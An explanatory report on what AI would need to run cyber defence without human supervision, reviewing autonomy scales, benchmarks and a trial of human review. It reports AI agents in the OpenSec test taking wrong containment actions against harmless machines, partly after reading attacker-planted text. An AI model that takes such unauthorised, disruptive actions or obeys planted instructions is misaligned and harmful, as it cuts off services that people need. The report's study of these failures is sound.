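# What AI would need to run cyber defence without human supervision

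## What a security operations centre does, and what full autonomy would mean

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team, tools and procedures an organisation uses to detect, investigate and respond to attacks on its computers. Banks, hospitals, ministries and large firms run their own or pay an outside company to run one. The staff, called security analysts, spend much of their day on alerts, which are automated notices that some recorded activity may be an attack.

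Software already does a large part of this work, and vendors now offer to automate the rest. Kaspersky's *Is it possible to build a fully autonomous SOC?* describes the goal as a centre where data collection, analysis, investigation and response all happen without human intervention. Software would then have to take over the work people in a SOC do now, and a single incident shows most of that work.

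### One incident, from the first email to the new rules

In an invented but ordinary case, a clerk in a hospital's accounts department receives an email that looks like a notice from the IT department. She follows its link to a copy of the hospital's sign-in page and types her password. The attacker signs in as her, uses her account to get into an administrator's, and then runs ransomware, a program that encrypts files so that the owner cannot use them without paying for the key. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the incident guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives both phishing for accounts and ransomware as examples of what a response team faces.

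Each step leaves a record. The mail server logs the delivery, the sign-in service logs the login, and the clerk's laptop logs which programs start. A log-analysis platform, or SIEM (security information and event management), gathers these records in one place and searches them. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite practitioner reports of big companies whose platforms take in tens to hundreds of billions of events per day. People decide which records to collect. Collecting more usually costs more, because most vendors charge by volume, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre points out in *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025). But missing logs from domain controllers, the servers that check passwords and permissions on many office networks, can hide an attacker's movement from machine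 to machine, according to *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025).

The SIEM then applies rules to the data it has collected. Suppose the hospital has a rule that raises an alert when an account signs in from a new country and, within the hour, starts forwarding its mail to an outside address. The stolen account triggers this rule. A person wrote the rule, or chose it from a vendor's catalogue, and set how sensitive it should be. A more sensitive rule misses fewer attacks but gives analysts more false positives to check, which are harmless events judged malicious. Other alerts come from endpoint detection and response (EDR), software on each laptop and server that watches for abnormal behaviour and can cut the machine off from the network.

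No setting avoids this trade-off, because real attacks are so rare. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large SOC in which only about one in 10,000 daily alerts (0.01 per cent) was linked to a real attack. At that rate, suppose a classifier catches 99 per cent of real attacks and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of harmless alerts. Out of 10,000 alerts, it will probably flag the one linked to a real attack along with about 100 harmless ones, so about 99 per cent of the alerts it flags will be false alarms. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson analysed this problem, known as the base-rate fallacy, for intrusion detection more than two decades ago, and it applies to AI systems as much as to simple rules.

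The next step is triage, which means deciding whether an alert is harmless, malicious or in need of investigation, and how urgent it is. Tier 1 analysts, the most junior, do this work. Software adds context (the clerk's role, her usual laptop, the reputation of the foreign address) and gives the alert a score. The analyst has to resolve what remains unclear, such as whether the clerk is on holiday or her phone is routing its traffic through another country. The quickest check is often to call her, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre counts the authority to question users about odd behaviour among the advantages of an in-house team.

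An alert may well go unexamined. In *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, a paper for the security training institute SANS, Fuchs (2026) estimates that large organisations receive more than 3,000 alerts a day. He cites a SANS survey in which two-thirds of SOC teams could not keep up, and in many organisations nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. According to Ndichu and colleagues, analysts under that pressure suppress whole classes of alert or skim by severity score, which leaves blind spots that a skilled attacker can exploit.

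Suppose the Tier 1 analyst does look, cannot reach the clerk, and passes the case to a Tier 2 analyst, who investigates. Software shows her the email, the foreign sign-in and the mail forwarding, alongside a remote session on a file server under an administrator's name. The session breaks no rule. It could be the attacker, or the administrator doing maintenance with the same tools, an ambiguity that Mohsin and colleagues leave to human analysts. The analyst happens to remember that this administrator never works at night, a fact not recorded in any database. She has little time to investigate. Fuchs quotes a figure from the security company CrowdStrike of 48 minutes for the average "breakout", the time between an attacker gaining a first foothold and moving to other machines, while traditional SOCs measure their response in hours or days.

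Containment means stopping the attack from spreading. The hospital relies on a third kind of tool for this, SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response), which carries out response procedures written in advance, called playbooks. The playbook for a stolen account locks the account, ends its open sessions and isolates the laptop. If the alert was wrong, a clerk loses an hour's work. The wards read patient records from the file server, so the playbook asks for approval before isolating it. Mohsin and colleagues describe a platform that likewise starts isolation by itself but waits for an analyst before it touches critical servers or privileged accounts. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a SOAR acting on the wrong thing can seriously disrupt services. The analyst must now weigh the risk that encryption may start at any minute against a night without records. She is not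 sure that the decision is hers, so she rings a manager. By the time they disconnect the server, the ransomware has encrypted a third of it.

Recovery is the slow part of handling an incident. When the US institute published the previous edition of its guide in 2012, response and recovery usually took a day or two; Nelson and colleagues now write of weeks or months. Software restores the backups, but people decide which services come back first, whom to notify, and when they can trust a machine again. The senior analysts, known as Tier 3, look for any foothold the attacker has left behind. In quieter times they also do threat hunting, which means searching for attackers who have raised no alert. Organisations divide the tiers differently. Mohsin and colleagues add a Tier 4 for policy, legal compliance and the large decisions in a crisis such as a ransomware attack, whereas Ndichu and colleagues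 stop at three tiers.

Finally, the hospital's staff add a rule that links an odd sign-in to any administrator session that follows it, and change the playbook so that the night analyst may disconnect the server on her own authority. Nelson and colleagues advise teams to share such lessons as soon as they find them, without waiting for recovery to end. The work never finishes, because the network, the technology and the attackers' methods keep changing. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that neither a SIEM nor a SOAR is a "set and forget" tool, and expects an organisation with an in-house system to keep several people working on it full time.

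### Automation and autonomy

The playbook locked the clerk's account without human involvement, which makes the step automated but does not make it autonomous. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) borrows this distinction from robotics. Automation means carrying out predefined tasks without human intervention, as when a factory robot makes the same weld thousands of times. An autonomous system perceives its surroundings, reasons about uncertainty and adapts its actions, so that it can reach a goal in situations its designers never programmed.

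The playbook's fixed steps were enough because its author had anticipated a stolen account and specified the response. If the attacker had instead stolen the account that the hospital's backup system runs under, the same playbook would have locked that account and stopped the backups. An agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out a series of actions with software tools. It could in principle look up what the account is for and choose a different response, which is why agents have revived the idea of an autonomous SOC.

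Supervision is separate from adaptation. A person is in the loop if she must approve an action before it happens, as with the file server. She is on the loop if the system acts by itself while she watches and can intervene. Approval slows the response, and Kaspersky remarks that this defeats the main selling point of AI agents, their speed. If nobody is watching, a wrong judgement can go unnoticed, a danger Mohsin and colleagues associate with what they call human-out-of-the-loop operation. Full autonomy in the strict sense requires both adaptation and the absence of supervision. The system operates in all conditions, and no person approves, monitors or corrects its individual decisions.

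Vendors use the word more loosely. Mayoral-Vilches gives the example of XBOW, an AI system for penetration testing, which means attacking computers with the owner's permission to find their weaknesses. In 2025 XBOW reached the top of a leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform through which companies reward people who report security flaws. XBOW's makers described it as fully autonomous and in need of "no human input", but they also said that their security team had reviewed the reports before submission, to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. Mayoral-Vilches argues that anyone who can veto the outcome is part of the decision, even if the review happens later. His company develops a competing system, CAI, so he has an interest in the question. But he says CAI is not fully autonomous either, and the fact about the review comes from XBOW's own account.

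### Two scales of autonomy

Several authors have proposed scales to rank the many arrangements between a playbook and full autonomy. Two of these scales follow SAE J3016, the standard that defines six levels of driving automation, from none (Level 0) to full (Level 5). A Level 4 car drives itself only within limits, such as one mapped district, while a Level 5 car drives itself anywhere.

| Level | Mayoral-Vilches | Mohsin and colleagues |
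|---|---|---|
| 0 | The professional works without any tools | Analysts handle all alerts and responses by hand |
| 1 | Tools carry out commands; a person makes every decision | AI ranks alerts and recommends steps; analysts decide |
| 2 | A language model suggests plans; a person carries them out | AI prepares and starts routine responses; analysts approve the critical ones |
| 3 | The system runs complete attack sequences in well-defined scenarios; people handle edge cases and check results | AI carries out defined tasks; analysts supervise and step in when it flags something uncertain or new |
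| 4 | The system also proposes or applies fixes, so that it covers the whole security assessment, under human oversight | AI runs the SOC's functions from end to end; analysts audit its decisions and manage policy |
| 5 | The system does all tasks in all conditions without human intervention | No such level |

The two columns measure different things. Mayoral-Vilches had penetration testing in mind and classifies systems by which of four tasks (planning, scanning, exploiting and mitigating) they can do by themselves. Systems at his Levels 4 and 5 can do all four, so the levels differ only in the range of conditions and whether a supervisor is present. *CAI Fluency* (Mayoral-Vilches, Wachter and colleagues, 2025) later restated the scale in terms that suit a SOC. It places simple alert filtering at Level 1 and automated triage and threat hunting at Level 3, where people still handle edge cases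 and strategic decisions.

Mohsin and colleagues designed their levels specifically for the SOC, and the levels differ mainly in who approves what. They assign a level to each task rather than to a whole centre. They also express autonomy as a number between 0 and 1, which falls with the task's complexity and risk and rises with the analysts' trust. Blocking an address already known to be malicious scores between 0.8 and 1, while investigating an attack on a flaw that nobody has yet described scores between 0.1 and 0.3. The hospital could therefore run its account-locking playbook at a high level and protect its file server at a low one on the same night.

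Their top level, Level 4, is labelled "fully autonomous". Their example is a platform that hunts for threats, contains sophisticated ransomware, begins the recovery, writes the incident reports and updates its own detection models. Level 4 still falls short of full autonomy in the strict sense, because analysts audit the system's decisions from time to time, and auditing is a form of monitoring. Analysts also manage policy, and it is less clear whether that counts as supervision. Any organisation has to tell a system what to protect and how far it may go, and giving that instruction once, in advance, doesn't interfere with individual decisions. But a person who keeps rewriting the policy because of the system's mistakes is correcting it. Of the two scales, only that of Mayoral-Vilches includes a SOC that runs without supervision. He wrote in 2025 that no such system existed and that Level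 5 might remain theoretical, for ethical, legal and strategic reasons as much as technical ones.

A level number means little without its scale. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) uses a different scale from the two in the table, so its Level 3 may not match theirs. On the survey's scale, 35 defensive systems spread mostly over Levels 0 to 2, while 47 offensive ones cluster at Level 3.

### What a system would have to be able to do

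There is no standard list of the abilities AI would need to run a SOC without supervision. Kaspersky lists largely practical obstacles: poor source data, tools that do not work together, analysts' distrust, business knowledge that nobody has written down, invented or manipulated outputs, the need for control, and audits that an unpredictable system would struggle to pass. Mohsin and colleagues say humans contribute contextual reasoning, business awareness and ethical judgement. Fuchs says they validate conclusions and provide contextual and ethical oversight. Ndichu and colleagues list gaps in the research on alert screening: validation in working SOCs, robustness against adversaries, performance across different environments, and the way researchers evaluate their systems. These lists overlap in places but divide the subject differently, and some mix the abilities a machine needs with the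 preparations an organisation must make first.

The hospital case suggests a division into five. The Tier 2 analyst grew suspicious of a session that broke no rule. She weighed the loss of patient records against the spread of the attack. She asked whether the decision was hers to take. Afterwards the staff had to explain to managers and regulators what they had done, and then they changed the rules. A system working alone would have to supply each of these itself, and for each one it is possible to state a test that it could pass or fail:

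- Creative intuition: the system recognises an attack that matches no rule, signature or example its makers gave it, and does so in time to contain it.
- Moral decision-making: when every available response would harm someone, the system chooses one that the people answerable for the harm, given the same facts, accept as justified.
- Staying within its authority: throughout a long trial, in which attackers plant instructions in the emails and logs it reads, the system takes no action that the organisation has not authorised.
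- Transparency: from the system's records an outside investigator can reconstruct what information it had, what it did and why, and can check the stated reasons against evidence.
- Adaptation without human tuning: after a year in which the network and the attackers' methods have changed and nobody has retrained or adjusted it, the system still keeps false positives and missed attacks within the limits set at the start.

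People would set and mark these tests, but the system could still be fully autonomous as long as they stopped supervising it afterwards. Some tests are harder to mark than others. A forbidden action in a log is a clear failure, whereas two hospital directors could disagree about whether the harm from disconnecting a server was justified. The results of the third and fifth tests also depend on how long the trial lasts, because an attacker who finds that the system behaves well in the first month can try something else in the thirteenth.

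## How much current systems do, and what human review adds

The hospital incident passed through triage, investigation, containment and recovery. Researchers have tested AI systems at each of these stages, usually one at a time and on recorded or simulated attacks. Most of these tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks whose correct answers the designers already know. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) finds fewer benchmarks for cyber defence than for attack, and warns that a system can score well by fitting a benchmark's format too closely. Coverage of defence is widening. For example, Microsoft has published CTI-REALM, a benchmark for writing detection rules.

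Many of the tests described here used models from 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones. The scores are therefore a poor guide to the best a system could do today. They are more useful as evidence of what kinds of errors systems make and under what conditions.

### Triage

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a task close to the Tier 1 analyst's. They replayed four days of recorded network activity, including a multi-stage attack, through a working SIEM. The agent received one alert at a time with no other evidence. It searched the SIEM for whatever seemed relevant, then either closed the alert or escalated it to a human analyst. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 belonged to the attack.

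The researchers compared five common ways of organising an agent, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In the simplest, the model makes up to three searches, then answers. Each of the other four adds a step meant to improve the answer: letting each result guide the next search, taking a majority vote across three investigations, having the model criticise its own verdict, or having it write and answer checking questions. Every design missed at least 40 per cent of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70 per cent. The simplest design caught the most attacks and used the least computing.

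The transcripts show why the agents missed many of the attacks. One design closed 98.6 per cent of the attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3 per cent when at least one search returned a record. A search may have returned nothing because the agent queried the wrong machine or the wrong hour, but none of the five designs checked whether it had searched enough before closing the alert. The agents also searched no more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating it, although a closed alert may never be reviewed again.

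The same team then built AIDA to correct these faults. It missed 3.1 per cent of the attack alerts on the same test and escalated 18.4 per cent of all alerts, barely more than the 18 per cent that belonged to the attack. But the test is narrow. Two kinds of web-server error alert make up 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and neither kind occurs among the harmless ones. A rule that escalated only those two kinds would have caught 98 per cent of the attack alerts with no false positives, though writing it would have required knowing which alerts belonged to the attack. Nearly all the attack alerts also come from scanning, the early step in which an attacker looks for weaknesses. Only two come from the later step of gaining an administrator's powers, too few to show how AIDA would handle that step.

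*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports a much higher score on the SIABench benchmark, where GPT-5 correctly classified 98 of 100 alerts, half of which were real attacks. Each alert comes with a selected recording of network traffic, as Tsegai and colleagues point out, so the model has to interpret evidence but not decide where to look for it. GPT-5 is also a stronger model than GPT-4.1, so the two results alone do not show how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the task.

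Other tests have found the opposite error, too many alarms. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave five models from 2025 the operating-system logs recorded around a possible attack, split into chunks short enough for a model to read. On logs from a large public dataset, all five models flagged all five attacks, but GPT-5 also flagged 12 of the 145 harmless chunks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116. A model that flags nearly everything will catch every attack, so a perfect detection rate means little by itself. Llama 4 Maverick flagged 24 of the harmless chunks from the public dataset but none of those from logs the researchers had recorded in their own laboratory. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), which tested models on research into new threats, concludes that they save analysts a lot of work but still have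 trouble catching what matters without flagging too much.

### Investigation

Once an alert looks real, somebody has to find out what the attacker did. To build *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) simulated eight attacks on a fictional company in Microsoft's cloud and collected the logs in 57 database tables. They wrote 589 test questions with the help of a language model. Each question starts from one alert, and the agent has to find a fact connected with another alert in the same attack, such as the account or address involved. It does this by querying the tables, usually in several steps.

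A correct answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer can earn part of a point if it contains something found along the correct path, with less credit the further that is from the answer. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 0.606, so it answered at most 61 per cent of the questions fully correctly. GPT-4o, an older model, averaged 0.293. Progress has been fast, but scores vary considerably between attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.825 on a case of email fraud, 0.567 on a ransomware attack and 0.491 on a long intrusion that the attacker controlled manually.

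These questions are easier than an analyst's in that each has an answer. The Tier 2 analyst at the hospital did not know whether the administrator's session belonged to the attacker, or whether there was anything more to find. Anand and colleagues came closer to her situation when they asked models to find every instance of lateral movement (the attacker's moves from one machine to another) in a set of logs. In the public dataset, the best model found 7 of 19 instances, with 30 false positives. The models were better at detecting data theft. GPT-5 found both thefts in the same dataset with no false positives, but two cases is a very small sample.

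### Containment and repair

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) let four models act against a simulated attack. The attack begins much like the hospital's, with a phishing email, a stolen password and a move to other machines, and ends with an attempt to steal data. Each model played 40 episodes, with 15 steps in each to read logs, emails and alerts and to isolate computers, block internet addresses or reset accounts. GPT-5.2 took at least one wrong containment action in 82.5 per cent of its episodes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most restrained of the four, did so in 45 per cent.

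According to Barnes, the models correctly identified the real threat whenever they acted, but they also contained other things, taking a little over two wrong actions for every five right ones. Depending on the model, only 38 to 54 per cent of containment actions followed a check of trustworthy evidence about the target. Claude Sonnet 4.5 contained nothing in 37.5 per cent of its episodes, which left the threat in place, while GPT-5.2 acted in every episode.

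The set-up may exaggerate the problem. The instructions to the models listed every containment tool with examples of its use, which could encourage a model to use them, and the evidence included text the attacker had planted to provoke wrong actions. Barnes also had no human analysts play the same episodes, so it is unclear how much better people would do. Even so, the result shows that the triage scores don't account for the harm a false positive can do without human review. A false positive takes an analyst a few minutes to check, but an unsupervised system would act on it and might cut off a server that people need.

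*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models plan repairs, the step after containment. The researchers broke into ten cloud computers using real attack methods, froze a copy of each disk and gave the copies to 23 models along with alerts from a security product. The models had to report what had happened and write a plan for cleaning up. The researchers divided the work into 280 checkpoints, and three other language models marked the reports. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, averaging 72.4 per cent across finding the problems and planning the repairs. No model found and dealt with every problem on any of the ten machines.

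The models did well at finding problems that an alert pointed to, but worse at finding what the attacker had hidden, such as a scheduled task that lets him back in after a restart. On average they found 75 per cent of what the checkpoints required about the intrusion itself and 59 per cent of what they required about hidden ways back in. All of them scored lower on planning repairs than on finding problems, GPT-5.5 by 35 points. Wang and colleagues observe that agents tend to make the obvious first fix and leave the rest undone. A partial score is worth less here than in most exams, because an attacker who keeps one way back in can start again. The test ended with the plan, so it did not show whether the repairs would have worked.

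Repairing software before an attack has gone better. In August 2025, DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven systems searched open-source programs for flaws that the organisers had planted and wrote patches for them, all without human help. By DARPA's count, the systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted, and supplied patches for 11 of them. This is the clearest case of unsupervised defensive work at scale. One reason for the success is that a system can test its own patch by rerunning the program with the input that used to crash it, then running the program's ordinary tests to check that nothing else has broken. A triage agent that judges a session on a file server to be harmless has no comparable way to test its verdict.

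### CyberAlly, a SOC in simulation

The benchmarks don't test how one system performs across all the stages while working alongside people. Mohsin and colleagues tested this with CyberAlly, an assistant built on one of OpenAI's GPT models. They placed it in a simulated SOC defending a seaport, whose offices, public websites and industrial equipment ran on 55 virtual machines. The exercise was part of a series in which four attackers faced ten defenders. The attackers tried to falsify the depth readings that ships rely on, disrupt the conveyor belt that loads iron ore, and interfere with the driverless trains that bring the ore to the port.

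CyberAlly sorted the alerts, looked up related events, suggested responses and opened tickets. The researchers report that false positives fell from 70 to 35 per cent, the average investigation time from three hours to one, and the average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes. They also report that the share of tickets created automatically rose from 10 to 75 per cent.

For most of the exercise, CyberAlly worked at Level 2 on the paper's own scale, where analysts approve the important actions. As the analysts came to trust it, they let it isolate machines and block addresses while they watched, and they sometimes had to reverse a block it should not have made. The figures therefore measure how CyberAlly and the analysts did together, not how CyberAlly would have done alone.

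These results have other limits. The people who designed the framework also ran the exercise. They had trained CyberAlly on two years of simulated incidents and on data from five exercises of the same kind, so the attacks may have resembled its training data. They report how often it raised false alarms but not how often it missed attacks. The mix of alerts was also unusual. If the 70 per cent refers to alerts, as seems likely, three in ten were real before CyberAlly was introduced, compared with one in 10,000 in the large SOC that Ndichu and colleagues cite.

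### Small error rates at 3,000 alerts a day

The share of alerts that are real attacks matters as much as the system's accuracy. Suppose an organisation receives 3,000 alerts a day, about the volume Fuchs estimates for a large one, and three of them are real, which is ten times the share in the SOC just mentioned. Suppose also that the system catches 95 per cent of real attacks and misjudges only 1 per cent of harmless alerts.

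On an average day it catches 2.85 of the three attacks and misses 0.15, which comes to about 55 missed attacks a year. It also judges 1 per cent of the 2,997 harmless alerts malicious, or about 30 a day. Of the roughly 33 alerts judged malicious each day, fewer than three are real:

2.85 ÷ (2.85 + 29.97) ≈ 9 per cent.

These error rates are close to the best in the triage tests. AIDA caught 97 per cent of attack alerts, and its published results imply that it misjudged about 12 of 1,022 harmless ones. About 95 per cent of its escalations in that test were real attacks, because attacks made up 18 per cent of the alerts. If three of 3,000 alerts a day were real attacks, the same error rates would mean that only about 8 per cent of escalations were real, and AIDA would miss 34 attacks a year. The best of the five ordinary designs would miss about 440 at its measured rate.

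Tightening the system would reduce false alarms but cause it to miss more attacks. Some of the 55 missed attacks would probably set off another alert later, and the system could catch them then. But an unsupervised system would have to act on its verdicts, and about ten of every eleven things it contained would be harmless. Most organisations deal with this by having a person check the verdicts before they are acted on.

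### What the reviewer adds

A human check presumably improves the result, but few works measure by how much. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) is one that does. Bono works at Microsoft, and the trial tested a Microsoft product, an agent that judges emails which employees have reported as suspicious. Normally the agent closes the emails it judges harmless and analysts see only those it judges malicious, an arrangement Bono calls "resolve-benign".

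The trial randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups. The 52 in the control group received 25 emails in random order with no help from AI. For the 59 in the "blind" group, the emails that the agent had judged malicious came first, but the analysts did not know that an agent had sorted them. The 56 in the "aware" group received emails in the same order and also saw the agent's verdict and reasons. The emails came from a set of 93 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported, of which experts judged 11 malicious. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and spotting a malicious email earned four times as many points as clearing a harmless one.

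The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, which left no mistakes for the analysts to catch. Bono therefore introduced some by reversing the verdict on 15 emails, with plausible but false justifications. Each analyst's queue contained two of these apparent mistakes by the agent, one malicious email marked harmless and one harmless email marked malicious.

Bono calculated the effect of the resolve-benign arrangement, which nobody in the trial worked under. The aware group judged every email, and the calculation combined their answers on the flagged emails with the agent's own verdicts on the rest. With an agent that makes no mistakes, as on the original emails, analysts would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. If a fifth of all emails were malicious, and the agent caught 80 per cent of them and was right in 80 per cent of its malicious verdicts, analysts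 would find 3.1 times as many. In both cases, about 83 per cent of the gain comes from analysts opening fewer emails.

The less accurate agent and its reviewers together would catch 70 per cent of malicious emails, compared with 79 per cent for the control group. Adjusting for the analysts' experience narrows the gap to four percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from chance in a trial of this size. Bono concludes that the arrangement saves a great deal of time without reducing protection.

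His figures also show that human review in this trial reduced false alarms but increased missed attacks, though he does not dwell on this. When an agent catches 80 per cent of malicious emails on its own, review lowers the figure to 70 per cent, because the analysts wrongly cleared 12 per cent of the malicious emails it had correctly flagged. On the original emails, where the agent alone caught every malicious one, review lowers the figure to 88 per cent. But the analysts also correctly rejected 46 per cent of the agent's false alarms.

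The most worrying result involved malicious emails that the agent wrongly judged harmless. Analysts who saw that verdict missed the attack 46 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for a control group who saw the same kind of email without a verdict. That is 2.7 times as often, which, rounded up, fits the claim that analysts miss three times as many attacks when an AI tells them an email is safe.

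Such behaviour is called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. It appeared only when the agent wrongly called an email harmless. When the agent wrongly called an email malicious, the aware group agreed 54 per cent of the time and the control group made the same mistake 48 per cent of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. However, each analyst saw only one such email, so the trial could not have detected a modest effect. "Bias" may also be a little unfair. Bono had told the aware group that the agent's harmless verdicts were 95 per cent correct and its malicious verdicts 80 per cent correct, which was true of their queues. Relying more on the harmless verdicts was therefore sensible, although it still let attacks through.

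Bono takes this as a further reason to stop people reviewing the harmless verdicts, since they mostly agree with the agent anyway. Yet the aware group still caught 54 per cent of the attacks that the agent had passed as harmless, and without review nobody would catch any of them. Whether that justifies the effort depends on the numbers. The table below applies the aware group's error rates and working times to the organisation with 3,000 alerts a day. (Bono's table gives the times in seconds, but they add up to the length of the whole task only if they are minutes: 2.8 for a malicious email and 1.8 for a harmless one.)

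| Who checks the system's verdicts | Attacks missed per year | Harmless alerts judged malicious per day | Checking time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 55 | 30 | None |
| Analysts check the alerts judged malicious | 180 | 16 | About 1 hour |
| Analysts check every alert | 150 | 430 | About 90 hours |

Checking only the malicious verdicts takes one analyst an hour and removes nearly half the false alarms, but she also wrongly dismisses about 125 real attacks a year. Checking every verdict would occupy eleven people every day. They would catch about 30 of the missed attacks a year, but would add more than 400 false alarms a day, because the aware group wrongly disagreed with 14 per cent of correct harmless verdicts.

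The table is only a rough guide because reported emails are not SOC alerts, and a fifth of the emails in each queue were malicious. Analysts who meet one real attack in a thousand alerts would probably overrule far fewer verdicts of "harmless" and catch fewer of the hidden attacks. The participants also had to give a final answer at once, while the hospital's analyst could ring the clerk or pass the case to a colleague. With more time and better access, reviewers should dismiss fewer real attacks than the table suggests. Checking the harmless verdicts would still take more work than checking the alarms, which is why organisations check the alarms and leave the harmless verdicts alone. Where this happens, the system already closes alerts without supervision, and nobody will look at the attacks it misses unless someone audits a sample of the closed alerts.

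The security team at the company that makes XBOW, a penetration-testing system, reviewed only the flaws the system reported. This review can remove false reports, but it cannot reveal flaws that XBOW missed.

Studies of AI assistants usually compare analysts who have AI with analysts who don't. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) tested analysts on simulated investigations, some of them using a product from Dropzone AI. Those using it finished 45 to 61 per cent faster and were 22 to 29 per cent more accurate. This is good evidence that the product helps analysts, but it doesn't show how well the product would do without one, which a buyer hoping to run a SOC without supervision would need to know.

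In the 2026 SANS AI Survey of 536 IT and security professionals, 63 per cent of practitioners saw significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats, according to Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human*. Two-thirds said AI guidance had misdirected them at least once in the past year, and 9 per cent said it had done so more than twenty times. These counts include only the mistakes respondents noticed, so they would miss an attack that an AI tool called harmless and nobody rechecked. Matt Bromiley, a SANS instructor, told Help Net Security that practitioners are comfortable letting AI classify threats but much less comfortable letting it confirm that an attack is real. Bono's analysts likewise used their own judgement on malicious verdicts and mostly accepted harmless ones.

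If people are slow and fallible reviewers, another AI system might do the job. The triage tests by Tsegai and colleagues offer evidence for and against. Having a model review its own work in the same session made its verdicts less accurate. In one design, the model criticised its own verdicts, correcting 16 wrong ones but making 79 right ones wrong. In another, it asked itself checking questions, correcting 25 and making 132 wrong. In most of the first design's reversals, the model had found no new evidence and had reinterpreted the old evidence.

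AIDA divides the work among four agents. The first decides what to search for, and the second carries out the searches. The first must then give a verdict and cite its evidence. The third sees the verdict and evidence, but not the reasoning, and looks for contradictions or gaps. The fourth, the judge, makes the decision or orders another round of searches, and it requires more evidence to close an alert than to escalate one. The judge corrected 31 wrong verdicts and didn't make any correct verdict wrong. On a smaller set of alerts, removing the judge lowered AIDA's F1 score from 0.952 to 0.895. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of escalations that were real.

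This is better than Bono's analysts did, though on an easier kind of case. It suggests that much of a reviewer's value comes from looking at the evidence afresh, which does not require a human. But AIDA's agents all ran on the same model, so they may share blind spots that a reviewer with different knowledge would not have. The judge could also consult only SIEM records, which would not have included what the hospital's analyst remembered about the administrator's working hours.

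## Creative intuition: recognising attacks nobody has described

Detection rules, signatures and playbooks all record attacks that somebody has already seen. When an attacker does something else, a SOC depends on people who become suspicious without a rule to prompt them. This is often put down to creativity or intuition, but it involves at least three separate abilities:

- Combining known techniques in a new way, or foreseeing that an attacker might.
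- Finding unknown flaws, which are weaknesses in software or in a network's settings that its makers and owners do not know about.
- Inferring a hidden opponent's plan from a few traces, most of which could also be innocent.

An attacker can achieve a lot by combining techniques and finding flaws, but a defender also has to work out what the attacker is doing. Current AI systems are much weaker at that.

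### A threat hunt, step by step

An analyst can use all three abilities in a threat hunt. Suppose that six months after the ransomware attack, a Tier 3 analyst at the invented hospital sets aside two days for a hunt.

A security analyst at a hospital knows that attackers have broken into other organisations through suppliers' accounts, and that the hospital copies large amounts of data to its backup server every night. She has never read of an attack that used both facts, but she combines them into a starting hypothesis. An attacker with the account of the company that services the hospital's scanners could hide the theft of patient records among the backups.

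She then needs a query that could prove her wrong. If she is right, the supplier's account should have signed in on nights when nobody was servicing a scanner, so she searches the SIEM for all the account's sign-ins over the past 90 days and compares them with the engineers' bookings. Even a simple search like this takes some exploring. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) describes the work as finding out how the logs are organised, writing and revising searches, inspecting sample events, connecting them, and deciding whether outside information would change the case.

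The query returns 41 sign-ins, of which 38 match a booking. The supplier explains two more as emergency repairs. The last took place at three in the morning, followed by a four-second connection to the backup server. That is too short to copy many records, so the evidence does not fit her hypothesis as it stands.

She revises it. Perhaps the attacker was only checking that he could reach the server, in which case he would later need a way to start copying. She looks for new scheduled jobs on the server and finds one that a different account created the next day. Either event could be innocent, but together they fit a plan. She found the job only because she had asked what the attacker would have to do next.

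It is still unclear how the supplier's account reached the backup server, since the network's settings should have prevented it. She and a colleague test a spare scanner and find a flaw the manufacturer did not know about. If they had only locked the account and deleted the job, the attacker could have come back the same way.

### When an expert's intuition is reliable

The analyst might struggle to explain why she thought of the backups. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when such judgements deserve trust. They had expected to disagree, because Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure without comparing options, while Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgement goes wrong. But both accepted the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as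 "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation brings back something stored in memory, which supplies the answer.

In one of their examples, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that an infant had a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how they knew. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the cues they had learned to recognise, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

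According to Kahneman and Klein, people develop this kind of skill only if their environment offers valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next, and they get enough practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Firefighting and nursing largely meet these conditions, but picking individual shares does not, because any public information that predicted a price would already have changed it. Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician checked his intuitions about which patients were about to develop typhoid by feeling their tongues. He did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

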